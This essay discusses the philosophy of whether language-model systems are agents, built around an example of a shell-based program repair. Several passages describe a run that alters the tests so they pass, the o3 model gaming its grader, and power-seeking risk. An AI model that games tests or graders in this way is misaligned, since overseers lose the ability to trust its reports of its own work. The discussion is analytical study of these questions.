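The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that systems such as ChatGPT are agents but aren't intelligent. In Barandiaran and Almendros's summary of his position, agency requires the ability to act and the autonomy to do so without outside control. Floridi also argued in 2007 that software agents are well suited to digital environments because both consist of information. The shell is a good example, since the program, the commands and the test results are all text. In the repair run, the model acts without anyone directing each step, so it qualifies as an agent under Floridi's definition. In the chat version, the model acts only by writing, and the user does the rest.

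Barandiaran and Almendros consider this too generous. They argue that a machine's output isn't an action just because the machine produced it. You act when you reach for a bicycle, for example, but not when the wind pushes you towards it. Floridi's defenders could reply that we need the broad use of "agency" for practical reasons. When a run deletes the wrong folder and no person chose the command, we need some way to say what did it, whether or not the system understood what it was doing.

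In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier replies directly to Floridi, rejecting the claim that such systems lack intelligence but wanting to reserve "agent" for something that things can be "up to". *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) develops this idea by examining what restricts an agent's choices. In the repair, the scaffold fixes the available tools and the stopping rule, while the choice of correction seems to be up to the run.

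It is hard to say what it means for an action to be "up to" a language model. Software picks each token partly at random, and chance isn't control. Removing the randomness wouldn't satisfy everyone, because the philosopher Helen Steward argues that nothing can be an agent in a fully determined world. People who believe that human choices are determined but still count as choices will see no special difficulty for machines.

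### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), recommend describing a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers accordingly, but a model may not pick one at all. Regenerating the model's final answer several times may produce a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, at any point in a conversation, the text so far is consistent with many characters, and each new token narrows them down.

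In this view, the model in the repair run is playing a competent programmer. After the first failed test, the transcript could continue as the work of a careful programmer or of one who tampers with the tests. The shell changes the situation somewhat, because an edit on disk commits the model to one of these continuations in a way that an unspoken choice doesn't. Writing the choice in its reasoning also commits the model, as long as the scaffold keeps that reasoning.

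Shanahan and colleagues see no need to explain the behaviour by supposing a lasting self behind the character with goals of its own. This claim is about the cause of the behaviour, and is consistent with saying that a character who repairs a program has really repaired it. They agree that role-play can have real effects, and they warn that a character with access to email or a bank account could do real harm.

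The o3 experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model is playing a character, because the version from late in training acted on what it had learned about the grader. A defender of the idea can answer that training only changes which character the model plays and how consistently it plays it.

Researchers could test part of this dispute by stopping the repair after the first failed test, generating a hundred continuations and counting how many repair the program, alter the tests or give up. Widely varying aims would support the picture of many possible characters. If nearly all the continuations pursued one aim by different routes, the model would have a stable tendency, though the experiment couldn't show whether to call it a goal or a very consistent role.

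### Model, scaffold or run?

So far "the system" has been ambiguous. Suppose the user starts the same repair three times at once, using the same model and kind of scaffold, each time on a fresh copy of the program. Two runs repair it and the third alters the tests. If the model is the agent, it both cheated and didn't cheat on the same task, whereas if each run is an agent, only one of them cheated.

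| Candidate | What lasts | Accounts it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its parameters, which hold no record of this repair | Butlin's, because the parameters carry the history of learning |
| The model with its scaffold | The software, tools and settings, which the user can apply to many tasks | Russell and Norvig's, because this combination can sense and act |
| A single run | The transcript and the changed files, usually until the task ends | Dennett's and that of Kenton and colleagues, because the run follows one aim and adapts to results |

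None of the three sustains itself, so none is an agent according to Barandiaran and Almendros. The model with its scaffold comes closest to meeting Foster's requirement that agents persist, especially if the scaffold keeps a memory between tasks.

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) doubt that any of the candidates is stable enough. They argue that we must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings, follow it through one session, recognise it in another and describe it without contradiction. All of this is difficult with language models because they store nothing between calls, give varying answers, react strongly to small changes in wording and interact with the world only through text. Perrier and Bennett think that tools and memory don't solve the problem. If the scaffold shortened the history and dropped the failure on empty lists, a later step in the run might undo the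 correction. What looks like a lasting agent would then depend on whoever or whatever selects the text.

Their argument is strongest for a model that answers separate prompts with no history, the simplest case they discuss. The repair run can reopen the file and rerun the tests, so some of its past survives outside the prompt. People also depend on notes, but Perrier and Bennett would point out that a person has a body and a unified mind to hold an identity together, and that a company has laws and settled procedures. A run has a folder and a log, which serve the same purpose less reliably. This difference can be measured, and Perrier and Bennett propose measuring the stability of these systems before, during and after deployment.

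For the user, the right candidate depends on the question. If the question is who altered the tests, the right candidate is the run. But a user deciding whether to allow another run needs to know what the model tends to do across many runs in that scaffold.

### The choice of frame

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that there is no single correct choice. They require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They say that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a commitment that the system doesn't determine. They call the set of commitments a reference frame.

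In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The boundary of an agent that uses a shell is unclear in the same way, because the shell can count as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. Whether anything adapts during the repair also depends on the frame. The model viewed alone never adapts, since it is a fixed function from text to probabilities, but the run viewed as a whole adapts when it changes the program after a failed test. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own method, since what it identifies as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes.

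The word "agent" can still be meaningful even if some frame makes almost anything an agent. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and two people who agree on the frame can still measure it incorrectly. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's approach could help to choose among frames by favouring those that predict or explain best. They haven't yet defined a frame precisely or formally proved their claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes too far for practical questions. Someone investigating the altered tests has good reason to draw the boundary around one run, as does a company to draw it elsewhere when deciding whether to retrain the model.

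### Facts and words

Several of these disputes would remain even if everyone had the full record of the repair and knew everything about the model. Others are about things nobody has measured yet.

| Question about the repair | Fact or word? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run change its commands when their effects change? | Fact | Experiments that alter the effects |
| Did training reward earlier steps for their later results? | Fact | The developer's training records |
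| Does the model represent what would happen if it chose another correction? | Fact | Changes to its internal activity that change its choice in the predicted way |
| Does the run keep the same aim when restarted from the same point? | Fact | Many continuations of one transcript |
| Must an agent have learned its behaviour? | Word | Agreement on what the concept is for |
| Must an agent sustain itself and have norms of its own? | Word | Agreement on what the concept is for |
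| Is the agent the model, its combination with the scaffold, or the run? | Mostly word | A decision about what to predict or whom to hold responsible |

Butlin could agree with Barandiaran and Almendros on every answer marked "fact" and still disagree with them about whether a model trained on whole repairs is an agent. Butlin says that his account leaves aside approaches designed for living things. Shanahan and Floridi also disagree less about what happens in the run than about how to describe its cause.

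Calling a system an agent can still have consequences, because Dung connects agency to the moral status of AI systems and to the risk that they will seek power. Having something to lose may matter a great deal for moral status, but a system with nothing to lose could still gain control of a server. To judge that risk, a developer needs to know what the system does when someone blocks its progress during a run, which doesn't depend on whether it is called an agent or an automaton.
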